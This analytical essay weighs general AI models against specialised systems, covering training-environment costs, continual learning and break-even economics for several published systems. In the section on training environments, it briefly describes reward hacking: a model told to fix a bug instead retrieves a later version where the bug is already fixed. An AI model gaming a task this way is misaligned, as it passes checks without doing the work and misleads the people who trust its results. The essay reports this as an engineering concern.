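Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that a generalist will usually do worse at a task than a system specialised for it. Training on several tasks can help when the tasks share some structure. Otherwise, they may compete for the same weights, so that training on one makes the system worse at another, an effect called negative transfer. Their main example is AlphaFold, a specialised system that greatly improved the prediction of protein shapes. They doubt that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry could match AlphaFold unless it had separate specialised parts. They expect users to abandon models that are too costly or unreliable for the field they care about.

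They also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. This seems like the weaker part of their case. As Chollet points out, the theorem weights all possible problems equally, while the tasks that matter in our universe are a special selection. A model could therefore do every office job even if it failed at almost every other conceivable problem.

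For the same reason, it doesn't matter much here whether humans are truly general. Goldfeder and colleagues say they aren't, noting that even Magnus Carlsen plays chess badly compared with a computer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides could be right, and an AI system that matched people across that tiny fraction would still transform the economy.

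AlphaFold is better evidence, but it comes from a field with a clear standard of success, where Ngo would also expect task-specific training to do well. The paper is also closer to his position than its title suggests. The authors want AI researchers to aim for systems that can quickly learn to exceed people at any important task, and to measure progress by how fast systems learn. They say their definition is most similar to Chollet's. They favour specialised skill, but want a highly adaptable system to acquire it.

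Long tasks raise another problem. A language model produces one word fragment at a time and builds on what it has already written, so Goldfeder and colleagues argue that its errors grow exponentially with length. In the simplest version of this argument, each step goes wrong with probability e, the steps are independent, and nothing corrects a mistake. The chance of getting through n steps is then

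(1 − e)ⁿ

A model with a 1% error rate per step would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. If the error rate fell to 0.1%, it would complete the 500-step task about 61% of the time, so modest gains in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible.

The assumption that mistakes go uncorrected is also too pessimistic for many tasks. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, which probably helps explain why general models now do so well at repairing real software bugs. But a chief executive rarely gets feedback as quick and clear as a failed test, so general models may remain unreliable for longer at the jobs Ngo has in mind. Dividing the work among specialised systems doesn't remove the problem of uncorrected mistakes, since each system can pass its own to the next.

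### LeCun's doubts about language models

More fundamentally, LeCun doesn't think language models will reach human-level generality, however much text developers train them on. He won the 2018 Turing Award, was Meta's chief AI scientist, and has founded a company, AMI Labs, to pursue a different approach.

LeCun's argument about data appears in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese news report from 30 November 2026. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion word fragments, nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in her first four years, and LeCun estimates that her optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, or about 115 terabytes in total. He rounds both totals to 100 terabytes, so a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through her eyes as the largest models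 get from text. He concludes that text alone will never be enough to reach human-level intelligence.

He proposes to build world models, systems that learn how the world behaves well enough to predict the consequences of actions. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* quotes him as saying that agents need such predictions and that language models cannot make them. He grants that language models are strong in code, mathematics and law. According to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he says they succeed at coding and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, unlike most of the real world.

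LeCun has kept this view as the models have improved. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that LeCun replied that AI still could not drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours of practice.

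The byte comparison is not very convincing. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so much of the data is repetition, while text condenses things that people have already worked out. People who are blind from birth also develop normal intelligence with far less visual data. The argument is about training on text alone, so it doesn't rule out general models that also learn from images and video.

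LeCun's driving example is evidence for the power of general reasoning, even if it casts doubt on whether language models have enough of it. One of the replies that NDTV quotes was that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. This is essentially Ngo's comparison with humans: a teenager needs only 20 hours to learn to drive because she can reuse what she learned before. If LeCun is right, general reasoning could still overtake specialised systems, but it would do so later and through a different kind of model, so specialised systems would have longer to spread.

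His examples of driving and robots also provide little direct evidence about cognitive work, and he accepts that language models are good at some large parts of it. His worry about predicting consequences does apply to management, however. A chief executive who closes a factory has to predict how workers, customers and politicians will react. A model can read thousands of accounts of similar decisions, but it is unclear whether that teaches it to predict the outcome of the next one. His stronger claim, that language models cannot predict the consequences of actions at all, is hard to reconcile with agents that plan changes to software and get them to work.

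Ngo had considered a related doubt when Filan asked whether neural networks merely recognise patterns. He agreed that AGI would need real reasoning, but he thought pattern recognition makes up much of human reasoning too, including the metaphors and thought experiments of great scientists. He didn't think explicit reasoning would necessarily require a new architecture.

### What we should see if general reasoning wins

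In the same interview, Ngo said he expected systems on the way to AGI to gradually become able to work for longer and to need less data in each new field. They would beat people at a wide range of tasks lasting five minutes, an hour or possibly a day before they could do work that takes six months or a year, such as starting a company. He guessed that each tenfold increase in task length would be about equally difficult, so going from a week to a couple of months should not be much harder than going from a day to a week.

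Success on longer tasks would by itself be fairly weak evidence for general reasoning, because developers can train models specifically for long tasks in fields with good tests. It would be more informative if models needed less and less data to become competent in a new field. The best tests, following Chollet, would use tasks the developers did not know about when they built the system, because they could not have prepared the system for those tasks.

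If this view is right, practice at data-rich work such as programming should also make models better at data-poor work such as management. Components that engineers design by hand should become less valuable as computation gets cheaper. The first AI system that can run a company reasonably well should have learned most of what it needs from other kinds of work, with little or no practice as a chief executive. It would count against this view if laboratories had to build new practice environments for each field and saw little improvement in other fields.

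## The case that today's general models rest on skills trained in one at a time

AI laboratories already build practice environments for particular kinds of office work, and they spend a lot of money on them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes this as evidence that general models are worse at learning new work than their test scores suggest. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, presents a dilemma that goes roughly as follows:

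1. Laboratories are training models to navigate web browsers, write financial models in Excel, and so on.
2. Either models will soon be able to learn such skills on the job, or they won't.
3. If they will, this training is pointless, because a model could learn Excel when someone first needed it to.
4. If they won't, AGI isn't close, because most jobs require skills that people pick up at work.

He defines AGI as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He is arguing against people who expect AGI within a few years and also have high hopes for reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks.

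Patel points out that people don't rehearse every program they might need before they start work. He finds the contrast clearest in robotics, where a person with very little practice can operate an existing robot by remote control and do useful work. The hardware is therefore already good enough, but no AI system learns as quickly as a person, so developers have to visit a thousand homes to collect data on picking up dishes and folding laundry.

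### The biologist's slides

Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of white blood cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a system to do this, because image classification is a textbook problem for deep learning.

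Patel objects that training such a system wouldn't be worth the trouble. It would learn what macrophages look like on this laboratory's slides, and the next small task would need its own training pipeline. Suppose the biologist spends 50 hours a year on these slides and her time costs $60 an hour. Full automation would then save $3,000 a year. An engineer would have to collect images, get her to label a few thousand dots, train the system, measure its errors and connect it to the laboratory's software. If this takes two weeks at $4,000 a week, the system pays for itself after almost three years. By then the laboratory may have changed its stain or finished the project. A new assistant, by contrast, might need just an hour of explanation and some corrections.

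Patel thinks a typical worker makes a hundred judgements a day that depend on this kind of local knowledge, and that these judgements vary between people and from day to day. If so, training a model on a fixed list of skills would not automate even one job.

The example is convincing for tasks this small, but the time needed to build a pipeline can fall. General models can already write much of the code, and if that cut the engineer's work from two weeks to a day, the system would make up for the time spent building it in about three months. The biologist would still have to notice that a task was worth automating, label the images and check the results. For many of the hundred judgements, that would take longer than making them herself.

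### How a laboratory buys a skill

An industry now supplies models with common skills, however. Barber and Denain collected information for the research organisation Epoch AI from 18 people at frontier laboratories, smaller AI companies and start-ups that build reinforcement learning environments. They published the results around the start of 2026.

To teach a model to use spreadsheets, engineers first build a working copy of a program like Excel. Someone who knows the work then writes a task, such as making a table of revenue by region from raw sales data, and supplies a reference answer. A grader, usually software, compares the model's table with that answer. If a task has no exact answer, another language model may score the result against a list of criteria. One copy of the program can support hundreds of tasks.

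The builders then have to guard against reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might look up a later version of the software in which the bug is already fixed. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named reward hacking as their main concern about quality, and one founder said that ruling it out takes "many many iterations".

A task's difficulty also matters because, as with DeepSeek's method, the model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts get the same score. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Once a model succeeds about 70% of the time, a laboratory might discard the task and move on to harder ones.

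Barber and Denain give these approximate prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, and rarely $20,000 |
| Computation used to train on one task | $2,400 |

The last figure is an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments. That figure is why a cheap but badly made task can cost more than it saves. A buyer who wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much.

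Sellers of these environments include specialist start-ups and older data companies such as Surge and Mercor, which can quickly find experts to write tasks. Laboratories also build environments themselves, partly to keep their plans secret. In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), who all work at Mechanize and so have an interest in the claim, argue that current models have outgrown the data that workers on a few dollars an hour produced, which once made up much of the training data. But a lot of the new work is still dull. SemiAnalysis, which reports on the AI industry, notes that environments for teaching models to use computers take considerable routine software engineering.

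Barber and Denain cite a press report that, as of September 2025, Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $1,000 a task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks, before the cost of computation. That is probably plenty for the programs most offices share, but it wouldn't be enough if every laboratory, law firm and accounts department needed its own tasks.

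### Experts who write the training material

Patel borrows part of his argument from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge argues that people give too much credit to larger models and cleverer methods, and too little to better training data. He says that Alibaba's model Qwen3 has practically the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs vastly better, almost entirely because of its data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, whereas Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions like those in the tests used to evaluate models.

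Much of this material comes from people. Laboratories have spent billions of dollars on doctors, scientists and other experts who write questions, answers and examples of their reasoning. Millidge likens this to the era of expert systems, when developers paid specialists to help turn their knowledge into explicit rules, except that models now learn by imitating the specialists' examples. This led him to expect AGI slightly later, because a system that could learn as well as an AGI shouldn't need so much preparation. Covering every human skill in this way would also be very slow and expensive.

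Millidge admits that he offers little detailed evidence, and calls his case "theoretically just vibes". He suggests training old and new model designs on old and new data to see where the improvement came from. An experiment published by the Dwarkesh Podcast did something close to this, using designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and text collections from 2019 to 2025. The result suggests that most pretraining progress between 2019 and 2024 came from better data, although the researchers call that a naive interpretation.

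Even if the finding is correct, it supports Millidge more than it supports Patel. The newer datasets were mostly larger and better-filtered samples of the web, which is a general improvement, unlike paying an accountant to write exercises. The experiment also ends before most of the spending on environments took place. In a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the author expects that better environments produced a substantial part of the later progress, in late 2024 and 2025. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits what laboratories are buying.

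### Teaching a common skill once

One reply to Patel is that training models to use Excel would make sense even if they could learn on the job. Suppose a laboratory spends $300,000 on a good replica of an office program, buys 500 tasks at $1,000 each, and uses $2,400 of computation per task. The total is $2 million, or $2 per customer if a million customers use the skill. It could easily cost more to have a million copies of the model each learn the program separately and make beginner's mistakes in front of customers.

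Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, and he expects the ability to share knowledge between copies to be one of AGI's main advantages. But he argues that people underestimate how much of a job depends on skills specific to one company, and that models have no efficient way to acquire those skills.

This answer seems right about jobs, but it weakens the dilemma considerably. If teaching Excel once is worthwhile whether or not models will soon learn on the job, then the fact that laboratories are teaching it is little evidence of which they expect. They may also want something to sell now. One reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast suggested that when OpenAI hired people from Wall Street to produce training data, it may have wanted a product for rich customers rather than a route to AGI. Patel's argument is stronger when it rests on the biologist's slides, which nobody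 will teach in advance, than on what laboratories buy.

### Could enough practice teach a model to learn?

A more ambitious reply is that training in these environments may produce the missing ability. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, agree that models trained on a small number of environments are brittle outside them. But they expect that agents trained on thousands of varied environments will be able to adapt quickly to new tasks, much as GPT-3 could after training on a huge variety of text.

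They estimate that this would take about 10,000 years of practice. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years without a break at five minutes each. Using as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining a frontier model would require roughly 1,000 times what R1's reinforcement learning used, or about 6,000 years of tasks if everything else stayed the same. They round this up to 10,000 because the other factors are uncertain.

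Writing that many tasks by hand would be far too expensive. Ten thousand years of five-minute tasks is about a billion tasks, which would cost $200 billion even at the bottom of Barber and Denain's price range. Longer tasks would reduce the number but cost more each. Barnett and colleagues therefore propose replication training, in which a model receives a detailed description of an existing program and writes its own version, and a grader checks whether the two behave identically. The internet has plenty of software to copy, and copying a large program would give the model practice at working carefully for a long time and recovering from its own mistakes.

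One weakness of the comparison with GPT-3 is that replication training would supply many tasks, but only in programming. GPT-3's developers could get varied training data with little effort, because the internet already covered almost every subject before anyone trained a language model on it. Barnett and colleagues themselves doubt that replication training would lead to the full automation of labour, because a model could become a sophisticated programmer and still be poor at management.

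Another comment on Patel's essay usefully proposes testing whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster, with no further training. If they do, training skills one at a time could be a route to general reasoning rather than a substitute for it. Experiments on transfer provide direct evidence on this question.

### How much can users already teach a model?

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* came before the dilemma. It responds to a June 2025 essay in which Patel complained that models don't improve with practice as an employee would. Patel compared using them to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending them away, and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No set of notes would let a beginner play well on the first try.

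Mowshowitz isn't sure the comparison holds. A model can read hundreds of thousands of words of notes, look up far more, and write programs to do the parts it can't easily do itself. Its user can also go back and try different instructions on exactly the same "student" as often as they like. Patel had said that a model became a useful co-writer after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but lost what it had picked up about his style when the session ended. Mowshowitz suggests saving such corrections and starting every session with them.

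He adds that training people is expensive too. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and several years of residency, and many employees spend years costing their employers more than they produce. A company that spent as much preparing a model for one role could also teach it to pass unfamiliar cases to a supervisor, as it would teach a junior employee. He thinks today's models could transform the economy without continual learning, because businesses would reorganise work around what the models can do.

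These are good answers to the claim that models can't be useful without learning on the job. They work less well against the macrophage example, because nearly all of Mowshowitz's remedies require somebody to do extra work for each task. He says he could solve Patel's problems if he had a team and focused on it, but the biologist doesn't have a team. The cost of training people doesn't change this much either. Her assistant's education is expensive, but it prepares him to learn thousands of small tasks very quickly.

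Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz reproduces, comes closer to meeting the objection. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is similar to reinforcement learning. He thinks models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but these are differences of degree, and models were improving at both. He guessed that an automated training loop run by the AI itself could probably handle Patel's podcasting tasks, but nobody had turned this into an easy product. He also thought that something other than learning limited models at most useful tasks. For example, they couldn't then match what human programmers achieved in three hours. Models have since become much better at programming, so the lack of on-the-job learning may now account for more of what they can't do.

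### Learning that improves gradually

The dilemma leaves out the possibility that on-the-job learning will improve gradually. In a few years, models might learn some things at work, but more slowly or less reliably than people. Training in common programs would then remain useful while models took over more and more of the local work.

Patel himself expects this. Later in the same essay, he compares continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and which developers are still improving. He predicted that labs would release some form of continual learning in 2026, but that matching human ability might take another five to ten years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects faster progress than Patel, also describes intermediate stages, in which developers fine-tune a model on its recent work every week and eventually every day.

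So the dilemma is best understood as an argument against sudden AGI from the current methods. If progress is gradual, what matters is how much data and human attention a model needs to learn one small task. Automation isn't worthwhile for the biologist if she has to label 2,000 dots, but it might be if 20 were enough. As the requirement falls, smaller and rarer tasks become worth automating, with no particular point at which models switch from needing trained-in skills to learning on the job.

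Millidge suggested to Patel that agents might do different jobs, become quite specialised, and send what they learn back to a central model. This resembles Drexler's fleet of cars, except that each agent would also learn for itself. Patel expects the benefits of pooling to diminish, because the millionth AI consultant is unlikely to see much that the others missed. That seems plausible for general consulting skills, but less so for knowledge of individual clients.

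### What laboratories have tried

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new changes its weights and can erase what it learned before. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a report from early 2026, describes the usual workarounds. Developers can mix old data with the new, or use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Low-rank adaptation takes little compute and works for small adjustments, but not for large new skills. The memory features in chat products only store notes for the model to consult.

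Google has published two more ambitious designs. Titans, from December 2024, adds a small memory network that updates its weights during use whenever the input is unexpected, while the main model stays fixed. Nested Learning, from November 2025, divides a model into parts that change quickly and parts that change slowly, so that new information is less likely to overwrite old. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard models on several benchmarks.

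However, the versions of HOPE had between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The tests showed that it forgot less, but not that it could learn new skills in real workplaces. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the work wasn't a breakthrough, because it probably just made the model forget a little less. He said one unsolved problem is that people have to give all such models neatly prepared data. Ali Behrouz, the Nested Learning paper's lead author, doubted that his method would be enough.

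Some people at the laboratories were more optimistic. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought the question was a distraction because he expected larger systems with more context to eventually become indistinguishable from human learners. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel still treats continual learning as something to come and repeats that models that can only leave notes for their next session won't do whole jobs as well as people.

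A working method for continual learning would still raise practical problems. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk, points out that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume that the model doesn't change. A developer that tests a model in March can't be sure the results still apply in June if the model has been learning from customers since then.

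Personal weights may also be expensive to run. A chip is efficient when it answers many requests at once with the same weights, and Patel calculates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to run efficiently. A large company could keep its own version of the model that busy, but somebody sending one request at a time to a private version might need over 100 times as much computation for each answer. This would be a serious problem for a small biology laboratory, unless what the model has to learn about the laboratory's slides fits into a small set of extra weights that can run alongside a shared model.

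## When specialised systems are cheaper, and how general models use them

Patel's biologist has too few slides to justify a system of her own, but a large chain of laboratories might have enough. To calculate the break-even volume, let F be the cost of building the specialised system, beyond what it would cost to set up a general model for the same task. Let g be the general model's cost per use and s the specialised system's. After N uses, the general model has cost gN and the specialised system has cost F + sN. These are equal when

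N = F ÷ (g − s)

If s is as high as g, the specialised system never pays for itself. The formula assumes that both systems do the task equally well and that prices stay the same, which is rarely true for long.

Suppose F is $20,000, enough for five weeks of work at the $4,000 a week assumed for the biologist's engineer. At this price, the break-even volumes for two published systems are very different.

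### A diagnosis agent

*DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for difficult medical cases, built around a medical language model with 7 billion weights. The system lists the facts of the case, searches the medical literature, proposes about four diagnoses, compares the evidence for each using exact quotations from the case, and chooses one. Each case costs $0.0072, compared with $0.0128 for Google's general model Gemini 3.1 Pro. At a saving of $0.0056 per case, it would take about 3.6 million cases to repay $20,000, or 36 years at 100,000 cases a year, one of the volumes the researchers consider.

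The result depends on which general model the hospital would otherwise use. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, which costs $0.0110 a case, the break-even volume rises to 5.3 million. DeepSeek's reasoning model costs only $0.0035 a case, so the specialised system loses money on every case by comparison.

But a hospital would care much more about getting the diagnosis right. On a benchmark of 915 cases, the specialised system got 60.1% right, compared with 50.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 42.9% for the DeepSeek model. (Gemini 3 Pro Preview, an earlier version than the one they priced, got 51.0% on about half the cases.) If each additional correct answer is worth v dollars, and the specialised system gets an additional share a of cases right, the formula becomes

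N = F ÷ (g − s + v × a)

Even if a correct diagnosis is worth $10, the break-even volume against Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls from 5.3 million cases to about 20,500. For work like this, a few points of accuracy matter far more than computing costs.

It's less clear that the extra accuracy comes from specialisation. The general models had to answer in one step, while the specialised system had five stages and a literature search. Without those stages, the same medical model got only 24.0% right. A general model might also improve a lot with them, and the specialised system could then lose its advantage. Bayeshi and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the medical model, suggest testing this with GPT-5.2.

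### A model that tracks ships

Platt and Nayak (2025), in *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models*, trained a model to answer questions about shipping, such as which vessels near Los Angeles changed course by more than 45 degrees in the past hour. Each question comes with tracking records for 200 to 500 ships, so an average query contains about 74,000 tokens (word fragments). They estimate that 10,000 queries a day would cost $2.19 million a year with GPT-4o, or $0.60 a query, but $8,400 a year with their own model, or about $0.0023 a query. At that rate, the savings would cover an outlay of $20,000 after about 33,500 queries, in under four days.

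The researchers used two general OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, to build it. These models wrote 21,543 questions and answers from the tracking records, and the researchers fine-tuned a small open model on them for 12 hours on one chip. The computation was cheap, but F should also include the cost of the researchers' failed attempts. One earlier model memorised patterns without understanding them, and another invented ship positions. The researchers also recommend retraining every year, so part of F is a recurring cost.

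Platt and Nayak's model got 75% of 100 hand-checked answers right, counting numbers within 10% of the reference answer as correct. They say this is similar to what larger models achieve, but they didn't report a score for GPT-4o on the same questions. GPT-4o and o3-mini also generated the reference answers, so the 75% partly measures how well the small model imitates its teacher models. The small model may save money, but we don't know how much accuracy a user would give up by using it.

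GPT-4o is also an old baseline. According to Kaliaperumal, in July 2026 OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, and $1 and $6 for its budget model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The ship model's average answer has 2,773 characters, or perhaps 700 tokens. At that length, a query would cost about $0.39 with GPT-5.5 and $0.08 with Luna, although any hidden reasoning would add to the cost. The break-even volume would be about 52,000 queries against GPT-5.5 and 264,000 against Luna.

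The ship model would still repay its cost in 26 days against a cheap general model, if 10,000 queries a day is realistic. It does much better than the diagnosis agent because the ship model's prompts are so long. The diagnosis agent also uses 24,000 tokens a case across its five stages, which offsets much of the savings from a small model's low price per token.

### The cheap general model as the competitor

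Many buyers would not choose the most expensive general model for a routine task, though specialised systems are often compared with it. Kaliaperumal compares Luna with GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's flagship when it came out eleven weeks earlier. On OpenAI's own figures, Luna did better on 7 of 10 tests of agentic and professional work, at a fifth of the price per token. It did much worse at recalling details from long documents, scoring 41.3% against 81.5%. This could be a serious problem for the ship questions, so the price of GPT-5.5 may be the fairer comparison there.

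A weaker model with a lower price per token can still cost more to run if it needs more tokens. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, tested this by running eight general models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. The five cheaper models used more tokens than the three frontier models at every level of difficulty, but still cost two to three times less per attempt. The frontier models' advantage was largest on tasks of medium difficulty and very small on the easiest ones.

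Developers usually build specialised systems for tasks that are common and well understood, and many of these tasks are easy for current general models. For such tasks, g should be the price of the cheapest general model that does the work well enough.

That price has also been falling. Kaliaperumal reports that input tokens cost $60 per million with GPT-3 in 2020 and $1 with Luna in 2026, so the price roughly halved every year. But GPT-3 was a flagship model and Luna is a budget one. From GPT-3 to GPT-5.5, the flagship price fell by a factor of 12, or about a third each year, while the models became far more capable.

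If g halves in a year and s stays the same, Gemini's cost per diagnosis falls from $0.0128 to $0.0064, below the specialised system's $0.0072. At a steady rate of decline, the specialised system would stop saving money after about ten months. However, s would probably fall too, because the owner could rent cheaper chips or switch to a more efficient small model, though switching would mean paying part of F again.

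Suppose both costs halve every year. The saving per use also halves, so a system with q uses a year saves

q(g − s) × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2q(g − s)

over its entire life. To repay its cost at all, it must therefore recover at least half of F in the first year. The diagnosis agent would need about 1.8 million cases a year to do this. With fewer, it would never pay for itself on computation alone, however long the hospital used it.

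F can fall too, as in the biologist's case. If it falls in proportion to g and s, the break-even volume for a new project stays the same. But the part of F that pays for people's time probably won't fall as fast as the price of tokens.

### How much visual work was worth automating

The largest study of these costs compared specialised systems with human workers, not with general models. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked which visual tasks American firms could profitably automate with computer vision. In a government database of occupations, they identified 420 visual tasks, such as checking products for faults or looking for anomalies in medical images. They then surveyed people who knew the work about how accurate a system would have to be, and estimated what it would cost to build one that accurate.

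Their estimate covers engineering, training data, computation and retraining over a five-year life. Based on a case study of one deep-learning project, they assumed that a typical system costs $1,765,000 to engineer and $242,840 a year to maintain. In their model, a firm automates a task if the system would cost less than the wages of the people who do it.

They give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking whether ingredients have gone off takes about 6% of their time, so automating it would save about $14,000 a year, far too little to pay for a vision system.

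Many other tasks would also cost more to automate than automation would save. Visual tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay in the businesses the researchers studied, but only 23% of that pay was worth automating if each firm built its own systems. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. The share of pay worth automating rose to 49% in a "bare-bones" case, where data and computation are free and a small team builds the system for $165,000 and maintains it for $122,840 a year. The bakery would still lose money on this system, which would cost about $720,000 over five years and save about $65,000.

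These engineering costs are much higher than the $20,000 assumed earlier. The next table shows how they would change the two published cases, leaving out maintenance and assuming 10,000 ship queries a day.

| Cost to build | Diagnosis agent instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro | Ship model instead of GPT-4o | Ship model instead of GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 3.6 million cases | 33,500 queries (under 4 days) | 264,000 queries (26 days) |
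| $165,000 | 29 million cases | 276,000 queries (28 days) | 2.2 million queries (7 months) |
| $1,765,000 | 315 million cases | 3 million queries (10 months) | 23 million queries (over 6 years) |

More visual tasks would be worth automating if firms shared systems. If one system could do a given task for the entire American economy, automation would be worthwhile for tasks that account for 88% of the pay for visual work. Sharing a system within an industry would achieve most of this gain. But Svanberg and colleagues doubted that this would happen quickly, because suppliers have to win over many separate firms, firms may not want to share their data, and a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound images.

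Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), including four of the first study's five authors, revisited the question in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*. In their model, firms choose how accurate a system to buy, instead of needing one that matches a person. Accuracy gets much more expensive as it approaches perfection, so a firm may do best with a system that handles the easier part of a task and leaves the rest to workers. They estimate that firms acting alone could profitably automate about 11% of the pay for visual tasks, mostly through partial automation. As before, the share rises sharply when firms can use the same system. The two studies' percentages come from different models, so the lower one doesn't mean that automation became less attractive between 2024 and 2026.

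A general model is an extreme case of sharing, because its developer spreads the cost of training over users with unrelated tasks. The bakery could in principle photograph its flour and ask a general model whether it looks spoiled, with almost no engineering. This is probably the main economic advantage of general models for small tasks. They wouldn't necessarily automate 88% of visual work, since they still have to be accurate enough and somebody has to take the photographs.

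Svanberg and colleagues expected general models to lack the necessary data for many tasks. They describe a manufacturer that wanted to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. They doubted that any general model would have seen enough of those parts. But a current model may not need to have seen them in training if the harness can show it pages from the manufacturer's catalogue. Whether this is reliable enough probably depends on how similar the parts look to one another.

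### NVIDIA's argument for small models inside agents

An agent can also combine a general model with specialised systems within a single task, rather than using one or the other for the whole task. For example, a general model could plan a drug-discovery project, call AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape, and use a small language model to extract measurements from hundreds of papers.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from NVIDIA's research group, argues that small models should do most of the language work in agents. It counts a model as small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion weights. The argument goes roughly as follows:

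1. Agents break complex jobs into steps, and many of these steps are narrow and repetitive.
2. Recent small models are good enough for such steps, especially after fine-tuning.
3. Small models cost much less to run and can be adapted in a few hours of chip time.
4. So agents should use small models by default and call large ones only when they need general reasoning or open-ended conversation.

The researchers estimate that serving a model with 7 billion weights takes 10 to 30 times less energy, computation and time than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. Software often needs a model's output in an exact format, and they think a small model trained to use only that format can be more dependable because it has fewer ways to get it wrong.

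They propose turning an agent's own records into training data. A developer runs the agent on a large model and logs every call, then removes private information and groups similar calls. Each large group becomes a candidate for a small model, which the developer fine-tunes on the logged examples or trains to imitate the large model's answers. The researchers suggest that 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough. An agent that makes 1,000 calls of one kind a day would collect them in 10 to 100 days, so the method suits steps that an agent repeats constantly and wouldn't help much with Patel's small local tasks.

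The saving also depends on how much of the agent's cost comes from steps that a small model can take over. If those steps account for a share r of the cost, and the small model is k times cheaper, the total falls to

1 − r + r ÷ k

of what it was. With r at 60% and k at 20, the agent costs 43% as much as before. Making the small model free would only reduce this to 40%. The planning steps may also be the most expensive ones, because the model has to read everything that has happened so far.

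### Objections to the small-model view

One objection the paper discusses is that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation because it understands language better. The researchers reply that fine-tuning can close the gap on one task, that small models are cheap enough to reason for longer, and that the steps are so simple that deeper understanding adds little. This is convincing for extracting dates from invoices. It's weaker when a step looks simple but sometimes isn't, such as sorting customer complaints when one in a thousand describes a crime. The logged examples may contain too few of these for the small model to learn how to handle them.

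Another objection is that large models may be cheaper in practice because so many customers share them. A specialised model with few users leaves its chip idle for most of the day, and somebody has to maintain the model. The researchers accept that this objection may be right in some cases and consider the question unsettled, but they expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to help specialised models.

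The diagnosis agent shows how large this effect can be. By its developers' figures, one chip handles about 58 cases an hour. If the $0.0072 cost per case covers only the chip, the chip costs about 42 cents an hour. A hospital with 10,000 cases a year would need it for only about 170 hours. If the hospital had to pay for the whole year, it would spend about $3,700, compared with $128 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It could avoid most of this cost by renting a chip by the hour or sharing one with other hospitals.

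Small models also run more efficiently when they answer many requests at once, as DeepSeek V3 does in Patel's calculation. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) ran a model with 1.7 billion weights on one of NVIDIA's B300 chips. Each token took 994 millijoules of energy with one user and 347 with sixteen. But the sixteen users each waited about three times as long between tokens, so a specialised model may still make sense for people who need fast answers.

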